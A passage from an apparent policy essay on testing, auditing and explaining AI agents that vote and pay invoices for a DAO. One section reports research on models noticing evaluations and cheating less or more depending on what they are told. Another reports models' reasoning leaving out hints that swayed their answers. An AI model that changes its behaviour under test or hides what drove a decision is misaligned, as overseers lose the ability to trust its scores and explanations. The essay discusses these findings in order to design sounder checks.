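Elsewhere, Capponi and colleagues report a human average of 90.8 per cent, only 0.4 points below the agent's 91.2. The human figure may be mislabelled, because it and the median printed beside it are identical to the agent's headcount scores.

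A third comparison comes from the study's results by type of proposal:

| Type of proposal | Number | Humans agreed with the outcome | Agent agreed with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way, calling for a change | 2,553 | 94.3 per cent | 99.1 per cent |
| Two-way, no change | 398 | 61.2 per cent | 63.7 per cent |
| Multi-option, calling for a change | 360 | 83.3 per cent | 89.1 per cent |
| Multi-option, no change | 71 | 42.1 per cent | 35.7 per cent |

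Weighting each row by its number of proposals gives 88.1 per cent for humans and 92.5 per cent for the agent, a difference of 4.4 percentage points. This is the fairest of the three comparisons because it uses the same mix of proposals for both.

### Easy votes and close votes

The outcomes of most of these proposals were easy to predict. In at least three-quarters of them, the winning option received 98 per cent or more of the voting power. Three-quarters of the sample were proposals for a change with two voting options, and the agent matched the outcome on almost all of these. A program that always approved such proposals might have done nearly as well, but the study does not report this baseline.

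The paper reports results for 156 contested proposals, in which the winner had at most 60 per cent of the voting power. The agent picked the winner in 54.2 per cent of them. These proposals were under 5 per cent of the sample, so an agent that got all of them wrong would still have scored about 90 per cent overall.

On the 118 contested proposals with a two-way choice, agreement was 58.1 per cent. The usual 95 per cent interval for a proportion *s* from *n* cases is

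*s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*),

which here gives 58.1 ± 8.9, or about 49 to 67 per cent. The range includes 50, so the agent may have done no better than a coin toss. It may also have been right almost two-thirds of the time. On the 38 contested proposals with more options it agreed with the outcome 42.1 per cent of the time, with an interval of about 26 to 58.

A researcher would need roughly 300 contested two-way votes to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a true rate of 58.1 per cent from the 50 per cent expected by chance. If votes were contested as often as in this sample, that would take more than 6,000 proposals, even if every contested vote were two-way, and no single DAO is likely to have that many.

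In the contested group, the winners' average share of the voting power was 37.4 per cent, although the winner of a two-way vote should have at least half. The total may include abstentions, or some of the data may be wrong. If voters often had "abstain" as a third choice, a coin toss isn't quite the right comparison.

Capponi and colleagues conclude that the agent keeps its advantage over typical voters in hard cases, but they give no human score for the 156 proposals. On average, 66.8 per cent of voters sided with the agent on these proposals, but only 45.3 per cent of the voting power did. The agent's choices would therefore look fairly well aligned if a DAO counted every voter equally, but poorly aligned if it weighted voters by their tokens.

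Overall agreement fell only from 92.5 to 91.7 per cent when the researchers withheld the discussion and the vote tally, which the agent could otherwise see. The agent is therefore unlikely to have reached the higher figure simply by copying the leading option. The researchers do not say how agreement changed on the contested proposals, where a tally would help most.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and current models may well do better. A new study would need a better test to show it.

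### Market reactions

The researchers also looked at the market, because agreement with voters doesn't show that a decision was good. For two-way proposals calling for a change, the token's price rose after 45.9 per cent of the decisions the agent supported and 45.7 per cent of those the DAO adopted. The value of users' deposits rose after 51.6 and 51.4 per cent respectively. The researchers take such figures as evidence that the agent's decisions are economically valid.

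Chance would produce rates near one half, because a token's price moves for many reasons within a few days of a vote. The agent and the DAO also made the same choice on 99 per cent of these proposals, so their rates could hardly have differed. The proposals on which they disagreed would be the informative ones, but the DAO did not follow the agent's recommendation on those, so nobody can observe how the market would have reacted if it had.

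The agent may also have had some hindsight, because its market data appears to have included price changes up to three days after voting.

### Whether agreement with past votes is alignment

A future agent that matched 99 per cent of past vote outcomes, including the close ones, would be excellent at forecasting votes, but a DAO might still not want to delegate to it.

Past outcomes reflect what voters wanted, weighted by their tokens. They leave out most holders and include mistakes. If the example DAO has renewed an overpriced contract three years in a row, an agent trained to agree with past votes will vote to renew it again. Holders may also choose a delegate because they disagree with the majority. Those who choose a delegate for being strict about treasury spending would be badly served by an agent that followed the majority in approving 92 per cent of it.

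Scoring a live agent against final results creates another problem, because its own votes affect those results. The delegate agent casts 3 million of the usual 8 million votes, so it would have a perfect record if just over 1 million of the other 5 million votes matched its own every time. Any such score should leave out the agent's own votes.

Measuring agreement is still useful for flagging votes to review. If the agent opposes a proposal that 98 per cent of the other voting power supports, it has either noticed something important or misread the proposal, and a person should find out which.

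### How DAOs hold human delegates to their voters' wishes

Human delegates face no test of this kind. House of Stake's expired charter for endorsed delegates covered turnout, published reasons and conflicts of interest, but not whether delegates agreed with the holders who gave them voting power. The main control on delegates is that holders can take that power back.

This control is weak if holders pay little attention. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) found that one delegate held more than half of the delegated voting power in ENS, while it took 13 delegates to reach that share in Compound and 16 in Uniswap. Tally, a website where holders choose delegates, sorts them by voting power by default, which helps those at the top attract more.

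Messias and Ide also studied forum posts from 391 addresses and concluded that delegates' interests often differ from those of the holders they represent. Their evidence on concentration is stronger, because forum posts show what topics people care about better than how they would vote, and most holders never post. The researchers cite earlier work showing that people who receive delegations become more active but may start to follow the majority. A human delegate with a high agreement score could therefore have the same fault as an agent that copies the tally.

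Testing agents but exempting people may seem unfair, but there is a practical reason for it, since an agent can vote on hundreds of invented proposals in an afternoon and no volunteer would agree to do that. A lighter test could cover both. Messias and Ide took inspiration from Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that compares a voter's answers on political questions with the positions of the parties. A DAO could put the same 30 questions to every delegate, human or AI, and show holders whose answers are closest to their own.

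### Building a harder test

Most of the test cases should be contested ones, where the agent's votes can matter. If the other 5 million tokens split 98 to 2, the agent can't change the result.

A small DAO will have few close votes of its own, so reviewers can use some from other DAOs and change the names and amounts. They should agree on the right answer under the mandate before they see the agent's. Many votes that divide the members still have a clear answer under the mandate. The buyback, for example, plainly leaves the treasury 6 million dollars short. If reviewers can't agree on what the mandate requires, they should probably rewrite it.

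The agent's score means little unless it is compared with a trivial baseline, such as always approving, following the early tally, or using the agent's previous version. Such baselines can be hard to beat. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave in 20 different ways. Their forecast beat an assumption of no change for only 11 of the 20, and was no better on average.

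Pairing a proposal with its reverse shows whether an agent responds to the substance or just tends to say yes. Fulay and colleagues paired "Sex education should be mandatory in schools" with a version that left it to parents. The example DAO could pair "Renew the supplier's contract" with "Let the supplier's contract end", and count a pair as correct only if the agent votes correctly on both. An agent that always approves would get half of the proposals right but none of the pairs, while one that votes at random would get about a quarter of the pairs right. The two versions must have matching consequences, so each should state what happens if it fails.

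Rewording a proposal tests whether an agent's vote depends on style. A request for 80,000 dollars should get the same vote whether it is written plainly or with enthusiasm about the community. Fulay and colleagues used five versions of their instructions because models can be sensitive to phrasing.

The cases should also be new to both the model and its operator. A model may have read about old votes during training, and an operator who has seen the test could write the answers into the agent's instructions. Reviewers can publish a hash of the cases before the test and the cases themselves afterwards, so that members can confirm nobody changed them. Because the cases are then public, reviewers will need new ones for the next test.

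The agent should retake the test whenever its model changes. It should also answer every case several times within each test, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Ten runs of one proposal show how consistent the agent is, but they count as only one case in the interval calculation.

The DAO should publish failed attempts and limit how often an operator can retry, because an agent with a one-in-ten chance of passing by luck on each attempt is more likely than not to pass at least once in seven.

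### Models that recognise a test

All this assumes that an agent votes in a test as it would in a real vote, but current models often notice when they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

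*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that in 96 per cent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. A DAO can't avoid models that recognise tests by choosing an open model that it can run itself, because Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being tested (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

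Reviewers also cannot rely on the agent to say when it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that researchers looked for signs of this suspicion inside the model rather than in its text, and found them in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

How often models voice suspicion also varies between versions. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, saw it in 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43 per cent from a version of GPT-5.5. A test that seemed realistic to one model may not seem so to its replacement.

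Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that models misbehave covertly more often when researchers remove the models' awareness of being tested, and less often when researchers add it. This suggests that models look better than they are in tests they recognise.

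*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described as tentative, in which a task tempted models to cheat. Telling the model in one added sentence that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The same sentence cut the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent.

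In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models dealt with warnings and restrictions during long tasks, and all six did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and wrong descriptions of the test moved the score in opposite directions.

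The results of the two experiments may be consistent. The sentence that peralice added also hinted at what the test measured, so Fable 5.2 may have reacted to that hint rather than to the word "benchmark". If so, reviewers should mainly avoid revealing what they are looking for. An agent given a test proposal that sends the whole treasury to an unknown wallet can tell exactly what the reviewers want to see.

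A pass mark is hard to interpret under these conditions. Suppose a DAO admitted only agents that cheated in at most 10 per cent of test cases. Fable 5.2 would pass with the extra sentence, at 7 per cent, and fail without it, at 34 per cent. If the gap ran in the direction Hsu and Arnesen found, the DAO could reject an agent that would have behaved well.

### Making the test more like real voting

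More realistic tests can make a model less likely to suspect that it is being tested. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working environments for tests. Williams and colleagues instead took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new one write the next reply. The new model suspected a test about as rarely as it did in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. In 13 cases where a behaviour's frequency changed substantially, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

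The forecast also greatly underestimated one kind of misbehaviour, which was 21 times as common as predicted, mainly because the simulated tools did not work quite like the real ones. A DAO that tests an agent by replaying an old proposal has to recreate the forum, prices and treasury balance of that day. If the agent can search the web, it may find the proposal's result.

Live proposals avoid this difficulty because nobody knows their results yet and they contain no invented details for the agent to spot. For a trial period, before anyone has delegated much to it, the agent could vote on every new proposal through its normal tools. It could still look up its voting power and see that it was close to zero, so the DAO might lend it a few thousand tokens, enough to make it look like an ordinary small delegate.

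The drawback of a live trial is its small sample. Two months might bring ten proposals and no close vote, so the trial can only supplement the written test. It also can't show how the agent will vote once it has 3 million tokens and people start trying to influence it, or whether it will pick up bad habits from other agents.

### A pass mark for the delegate agent

The example DAO might adopt this rule:

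> The delegate agent votes against any spending that would leave the treasury unable to pay three years of approved contracts. Otherwise it votes for the option that best serves users for the money, and abstains if the answer is unclear. Before admission, and after any change of model or standing instructions, the agent votes on 100 pairs of opposite proposals that neither it nor its operator has seen. It must vote correctly on both proposals in at least 80 pairs and clearly outscore every simple rule that reviewers test alongside it. It must never support spending that plainly breaks the three-year limit. A new agent or model then votes on live proposals for two months with no more than 5,000 delegated tokens.

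With 80 correct pairs out of 100, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 72 to 88 per cent. The whole range is well above the 25 per cent expected from coin tosses, but the agent may still be wrong on more than a quarter of such pairs. Members may want a higher pass mark, but one of 95 would exclude some good agents and tempt reviewers to write easier cases.

The ban on plain breaches needs its own calculation. If 60 of the pairs test the three-year limit and the agent makes no mistake on any of them, its true failure rate could still be as high as 5 per cent. To lower that upper bound to 1 per cent, reviewers would need about 300 pairs without a mistake. It would be less work to have the treasury contract reject any payment that breaks the limit, however the agent votes.

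## Keeping records that an auditor can check

An agent's test results are useful only if the model that passed the test is the one that later votes or pays. Members cannot check this because they see the agent's votes and payments but not the computer that runs it. Agent rules should therefore require auditability, meaning that an outsider can establish what an agent did and with which model, inputs and authority.

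Suppose a supplier sent the example DAO an invoice for 12,000 dollars, and the operator agent paid 21,000. An auditor would have four questions:

| Question | What the auditor wants to find | What the blockchain shows |
|---|---|---|
| Which model ran? | The version and instructions that the DAO admitted | Nothing |
| On what inputs? | The invoice as the agent received it | Nothing |
| With what authority? | An approved contract under which the DAO owed this money | Only that the agent's key had permission to pay this supplier |
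| What did it do? | The payment | The amount, recipient and time |

On its own, the blockchain shows only what the agent did. The treasury contract allowed the payment because the supplier was on the approved list and the amount was under the daily cap, but it could not check that the DAO owed only 12,000 dollars. The blockchain also shows only the actions that the agent takes on it. It has no record of an email promising a supplier more work, or of an invoice that the agent ignores.

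### A log entry for one payment

The operating company has to record the rest. The software around the model should write the log, because a language model's own account of its work can be wrong. The entry for the mistaken payment might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 4,182 |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 10:42 UTC |
| Model | Exact name and version, with a hash of the weights if they are public |
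| Instructions | Hash of the standing instructions and saved memory |
| Settings | Random seed and anything else needed to repeat the run |
| Input | Hash of the invoice file |
| Tool results | Invoice reader: supplier 17, 21,000 dollars |
| Authority | The vote that approved the supplier's contract, and the vote that admitted the agent |
| Decision | Pay supplier 17 the sum of 21,000 dollars |
| Previous entry | Hash of entry 4,181 |
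| Signature | The operating company's, covering everything above |

This entry already locates the fault. The invoice reader swapped two digits, and the model acted on the number it was given.

Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so the entries form a chain. If *e*ₙ is the content of entry *n* and *H* is the hash function, then

*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

The agent's software sends *h*ₙ with the payment request, and the treasury contract stores it next to the payment. The contract should reject any request that lacks *h*ₙ.

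Now suppose the operating company, which has to repay wrong payments, wants to hide the mistake. It forges an invoice for 21,000 dollars, puts the forgery's hash in entry 4,182 and signs the entry again. An auditor would check it as follows:

1. Hash the invoice file and compare the result with the entry. They match, because the company changed both.
2. Hash the entry and compare the result with the hash in entry 4,183. They differ, unless the company has also rewritten every later entry.
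3. Compare the entry's hash with the one stored beside the payment. They differ, and the company cannot change the stored one.

The chain also protects entries that led to no payment. If entry 4,180 records that the agent refused an invoice, the company cannot delete that entry unnoticed once a later payment has posted the chain's latest hash. On days without payments, the company should still post the latest hash.

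This method costs almost nothing, since a typical hash is 32 bytes long. However, it only protects a record from later changes, and the company could have named the wrong model or recorded a forged invoice from the start. The DAO can easily guard against forged invoices by having suppliers send theirs to a mailbox it controls, which records each file's hash on arrival. It is harder to check which model the company used.

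### Replaying the decision

If a model's weights are public, an auditor can download the recorded version, give it the recorded instructions and invoice, and see whether it makes the same decision. This takes about as much computation as the original run. With a closed model, the auditor has to trust the provider to run the right version, and can't repeat the check once the provider has retired that version.

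Even an honest replay can give a different result. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which a recorded seed can reproduce, but rounding is a harder problem. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a total. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds down each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Allen and colleagues note that the order can vary between types of hardware, and sometimes between runs on the same machine. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, unrelated to a DAO's tokens. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that one changed token changes every later one.

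Developers can force the hardware to add in a fixed order, or accept differences within a measured tolerance. An auditor of payments can also ignore the wording and compare only the recipient and the amount. Some mismatches will remain even when the log is honest. If the operator agent handles ten invoices a day and randomly gets 1 per cent wrong, it will make about 36 mistakes a year, and replaying most of them will give the right amount instead of the logged one. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence of a false log, but thirty that all favour one supplier would be hard to explain innocently.

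### Attestation by secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When it starts, the hardware hashes the software inside and signs a report of the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. This covers the model only if the software checks the hash of the weights before loading them, and it covers a particular payment only if the signed report includes the hash of that payment's log entry.

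*Toward Web 4.0* finds that industry has adopted this method more widely than the alternatives. It works with any model and slows the model down least, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's protections.

In September 2026 researchers published two ways to break them. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's system that lets whoever controls the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a server, forge valid reports. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged reports on Intel's system with a small, cheap device that takes minutes to install in a server.

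The owner of a server has the access that both attacks need. So if the operating company runs the agent on its own machines, attestation is weakest against the party that the DAO wants to check. Renting the machines from a large cloud company is safer, because the operating company would then need help from someone inside the cloud company.

A genuine report may also come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client verified a legitimate server but sent its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. This is another reason to require that the report cover the log entry itself.

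### Proving a model's computation

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an output without depending on a chip's secrets. The model's provider publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. With each response, the provider supplies a proof that the committed model computed the output from the given input. Anyone can check this proof without having the weights. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

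In May 2026, *Toward Web 4.0* judged such proofs far too slow for agents that must respond within a second. The most capable system it covered could handle a language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and took up to 15 minutes per proof. Two systems for larger models, FlashProve and Solberg's Sable, followed in November. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way to detect, for example, a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model.

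| System | Model and parameters | Text covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | Not stated | 22 seconds |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama 3, 8 billion | 1 token | 150 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
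| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 seconds |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things, so the times are only roughly comparable. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, whereas a FlashProve proof, according to Solberg, by default checks only the token that follows a given text.

Proofs still take far more computation than the work they check. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference, and Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable on Qwen2.5. But an agent that pays invoices does little work. Solberg estimates that a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. The example DAO would pay about 234 dollars a year for ten invoices a day, each within that length. A wait of a minute and a half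 doesn't matter for an invoice either. The proofs would take up about half a terabyte a year, so the DAO would put only their hashes on the blockchain. An auditor could check each proof in 19 seconds on a single processor core.

Sable has two drawbacks for a DAO. Its proofs leak information about the weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public. It also avoids the rounding problem by proving the calculations of a converted model that uses only whole numbers. On a standard text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 predicted the same next token as the ordinary version only 86.3 per cent of the time. Two other models lost at most 1.7 points on tests of knowledge and arithmetic after conversion, so converting a model need not make it much worse. But because conversion can change a model's outputs, the DAO would have to put the whole-number version through its admission tests.

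### Proofs that check only a sample

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, avoids the conversion by proving randomly chosen parts of an ordinary run. If a share σ of the work is bad and the proof covers *k* random samples, the chance of missing all the bad work is

(1 − σ)ᵏ.

If half the work is bad and the auditor checks 105 samples, the chance that the bad work goes undetected is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. A provider that ran a cheaper model throughout would have almost no chance of escaping detection, even after an enormous number of attempts.

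However, Song's system by default guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens are bad. A dishonest operator may need to change only one token to turn 12,000 dollars into 21,000. If the reply has 200 tokens and each of 105 samples picks one at random, the chance of missing the change is 0.995¹⁰⁵, or 59 per cent. A sampled proof is reasonable for checking which model a provider generally runs, but not for checking whether a particular payment is right.

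*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) makes a similar trade-off. Its method commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM, an older system that proves the entire computation, took 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. The newer method is much faster because the auditor checks only the values along a path through the model's network.

### What a perfect proof would miss

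Allen and colleagues describe a demonstration by NovaNet in which an agent uses a model to decide whether to authorise a payment, and a hash of the proof goes on a blockchain. This set-up would not have prevented the 21,000-dollar payment, because the invoice reader gave the model a wrong number and the proof would have confirmed that the model processed that number correctly. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee that outside tools' outputs are true. An auditor still needs the invoice from the DAO's own mailbox.

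An operator could also run a model twenty times and prove only the run it prefers. Sable limits this by deriving the random seed from a number the client chooses. The example DAO could supply that number after its mailbox has recorded the invoice, so the company cannot change the seed or the input.

Other projects use zero-knowledge proofs to verify something other than a model's computation. *DAO-Agent* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses them to prove how much each agent contributed to a joint task. Suppose two trading agents would earn 2,000 and 4,000 dollars separately but 10,000 together. The weaker agent adds 2,000 if it starts first and 6,000 if it joins second, so its average contribution, called its Shapley value, is 4,000. The stronger agent's is 6,000. The calculation has to consider every possible group of agents, and the number of groups doubles with each agent added, so it is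 impractical to run on a blockchain for more than a few agents. DAO-Agent does the calculation off the blockchain and posts a short proof that the result is correct.

It also stores hashes of the agents' outputs on the blockchain, so that no agent can secretly revise its work after seeing the others'. This may be useful to a DAO that wants to share out rewards, but the hashes don't show which model wrote an output, or whether a person did.

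Xia and colleagues say that checking a proof uses about 27,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. That looks too low, because the usual check for this type of proof uses well over 100,000 gas.

### Letting a result stand unless someone challenges it

Under an optimistic scheme, the operator posts a result and a deposit without proving the result is correct. The result becomes final if nobody disputes it by a deadline.

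If a challenger posts a different result, a smart contract settles the dispute. Both sides commit to a record of every step of their computation, then submit their state at the midpoint. If the states match, the disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The contract keeps halving the disputed part until one step remains, which it can carry out itself to determine who is right. The loser forfeits the deposit. A computation of a billion steps takes about 30 rounds.

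Arbitrum and Optimism, two networks that process transactions for Ethereum, use this method for ordinary programs. It is harder with AI models, because rounding can make runs by honest operators differ and recording every step is slow. *Toward Web 4.0* reports that researchers have made it work for a model with 7 billion parameters on ordinary PCs.

The scheme depends on at least one honest person who has the model and the inputs and checks the result. A small DAO may not have anyone like that, especially if its invoices are confidential. The payment also has to wait until the deadline passes, since a successful challenge doesn't bring the money back. A three-day delay is harmless for an invoice due in a month, but it would make the scheme useless for an agent that trades. ERC-8004's validation registry could publish the results of such checks, but no one uses it.

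### What the operator agent needs

For the example DAO, the cheapest good option is probably an open model that gives the same output on every run, such as one of Sable's whole-number versions. An auditor with a suitable graphics processor could then replay a decision for about a fiftieth of the cost of proving it, and any mismatch would be real evidence that the record is false. A proof would add little except for members who lack the hardware. Proofs are more valuable for closed models, which outsiders cannot replay.

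The contract with the operating company could put the duties this way:

> The company records every invoice the agent receives, including those it refuses, in the agreed format. It runs a model whose decisions an auditor can repeat exactly, and keeps the files for as long as a supplier could sue. Each month an auditor chosen by the members replays every payment and asks suppliers to confirm 30 invoices picked at random.

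The replays can be automatic, but confirming an invoice takes somebody's time, so the rule uses a sample. If 30 of the month's 300 invoices are false, a sample of 30 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. If only three are false, the chance falls to about 27 per cent, so the auditor should also confirm every unusually large invoice.

### Who may see the log

Members have good reason to want the entire log made public, but it contains freelancers' bank details and prices that suppliers would rather hide from competitors. A trading agent's log is even more sensitive. If other traders can see that the agent is halfway through a large sale of tokens, they can sell first and push the price down.

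Putting only hashes on the blockchain avoids most of this, provided nobody can guess what was hashed. Someone who knew the format of an invoice could hash every plausible amount until one matched, so the company should add a long random number to each file before hashing it. If a freelancer has a legal right to have personal data deleted, the company can delete the file and the random number. The hash remains, but nobody can use it to recover the details. But the auditor can no longer check that entry, so the DAO should find out how long the law allows it to keep such files.

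Different people need different parts of the log:

- the public can see the hashes, the payments, the name of the model and the auditor's findings;
- each supplier can see the entries about its own invoices;
- the auditor can see everything, including the agent's instructions, under a duty of confidence.

Trading records can become public once the trade is complete. Keeping the auditor's findings secret would be much harder to justify, although Delaware's draft would sometimes require it. The DAO itself should pay the auditor, because an auditor who depends on the operating company for work has a reason to be lenient.

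Technology can reduce the conflict between openness and privacy but not remove it. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a payment matches the amount on an invoice signed by the supplier, without revealing the invoice. The calculation being proved is tiny compared with a language model's. Secure hardware can also protect private data while the agent works on it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes encrypting data so that only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read it. But if a supplier says an invoice is forged, someone still has to read it.

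### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Both the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems used in listed fields such as recruitment and credit, and the later date to AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices.

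Most DAO agents would probably fall outside the high-risk category, because the list doesn't include paying invoices or voting on a treasury's spending. It does include systems meant to influence how people vote in elections or referendums, but that almost certainly means public votes, since the entry comes under the heading of justice and democratic processes. The entry therefore probably doesn't cover the adviser agent, even on Polkadot, which calls its votes referendums.

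An agent could come under the rules if its task changed. If the operator agent began to rate freelancers' performance and decide whose contracts to end, it would be managing workers, which is on the list. Assessing an individual's creditworthiness is also on the list. A service like Aave seems to fall outside that item because it lends against collateral without judging the borrower, but a DAO that used an agent to make unsecured loans to people would not.

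The Act can apply to a DAO with no office in Europe if the DAO provides or deploys a system whose output people in the EU use. It might also apply to a DAO with no legal entity, since the definition of a deployer includes any "other body" that uses a system under its authority. A DAO that keeps logs for as long as its suppliers can sue would usually keep them well beyond the six-month minimum.

### What a DAO records about people

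DAOs keep far less detailed records of their human members. Most votes are public, so anyone can see how an address voted and with how many tokens. Nobody records what the voter read beforehand, and the person behind the address may be unknown. Allen and colleagues note that some DAOs are starting to offer private voting, partly to protect members from bribery and pressure.

A DAO can reasonably record more about an agent than about a human member, because an agent does not need privacy and its inputs are easy to log. Logging everything that members read before they voted would be surveillance, and would drive many of them away. A DAO can instead ask members what happened, although people forget and sometimes lie.

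The case for lighter records is weaker for people who handle the treasury. When two members sign an 80,000-dollar payment, the blockchain shows both signatures but not whether either member opened the invoice. The treasury contract could require an invoice's hash from human signers too. This would take them only a few seconds and would show an auditor which document they claimed to be paying, though it would not prove they had read it.

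## Requiring explanations for an agent's decisions

An auditor with a complete log can reproduce an agent's vote exactly and still not know the reason for it. Suppose a team of developers asks the example DAO for 120,000 dollars to build a mobile app, and the delegate agent votes no. The log contains the application, the model's version and the vote. But the application contains dozens of facts, and the log doesn't show which of them led the agent to reject it.

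Rules for agents can require explainability, meaning that someone can state the reasons for an agent's decision in a form that people can understand and test.

### Who needs an explanation

Members who want to contest the vote need the explanation before voting closes, and it must be specific enough to dispute. "This is poor value" gives them little to argue against. If the agent cites a similar app that cost 60,000 dollars in 2025, a member who remembers that the 2025 app never worked can challenge the comparison.

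A reviewer looking for errors can wait longer for an explanation, but needs to know what actually caused the agent's vote. If the agent rejects every team that is new to the DAO and gives price as the reason each time, members may accept its explanations for years without noticing the fault.

The developers want a **justification**, in plain language, that covers which part of the mandate counted against them and what they could change before they apply again. An explanation can be true without justifying the decision. If the agent voted no because the team wrote in poor English, knowing that is useful to the reviewer, but it doesn't justify the vote, and the DAO owes the developers an apology.

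Anyone can check by reading whether the fact an agent cites is true and whether the mandate makes it a good reason. Checking whether that fact affected the vote is much harder.

### What an explanation can consist of

The simplest kind of explanation is a written rationale that the agent publishes with its vote, as in Cybergov and the DAO-AI study. Rationales are easy to produce and read, but a language model can write a persuasive one for either side.

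Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, often called a chain of thought, can influence the answer because it comes first, but it doesn't have to.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "the vote would change if the budget were halved". It is the easiest kind of explanation to test, because a reviewer can halve the budget and have the agent decide again.

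Finally, researchers can look for evidence inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and several tools are meant to translate these into words.

### Influences that models leave out

Researchers usually test a model's visible reasoning by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

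*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to somebody's opinion 53.9 per cent of the time, the second-lowest rate of the six kinds. This is a concern for a DAO, where a proposal may well mention that a founder supports it.

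A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the admission, but final answers may omit it because they are shorter. Either way, a published rationale is a worse guide than the reasoning behind it, so the operator should log both when the model's provider releases the reasoning.

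Even a full chain of thought may contain steps that did not affect the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed steps one at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. For OpenAI's o4-mini, removing a step changed the answer 74 to 88 per cent of the time on five of six tasks, but the answers of most general-purpose models hardly depended on individual steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model can keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. It also cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. If so, the delegate agent's reasoning is probably more reliable when it calculates whether the treasury can cover three years of contracts than when it judges whether users would like an app.

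### Whether explanations predict behaviour

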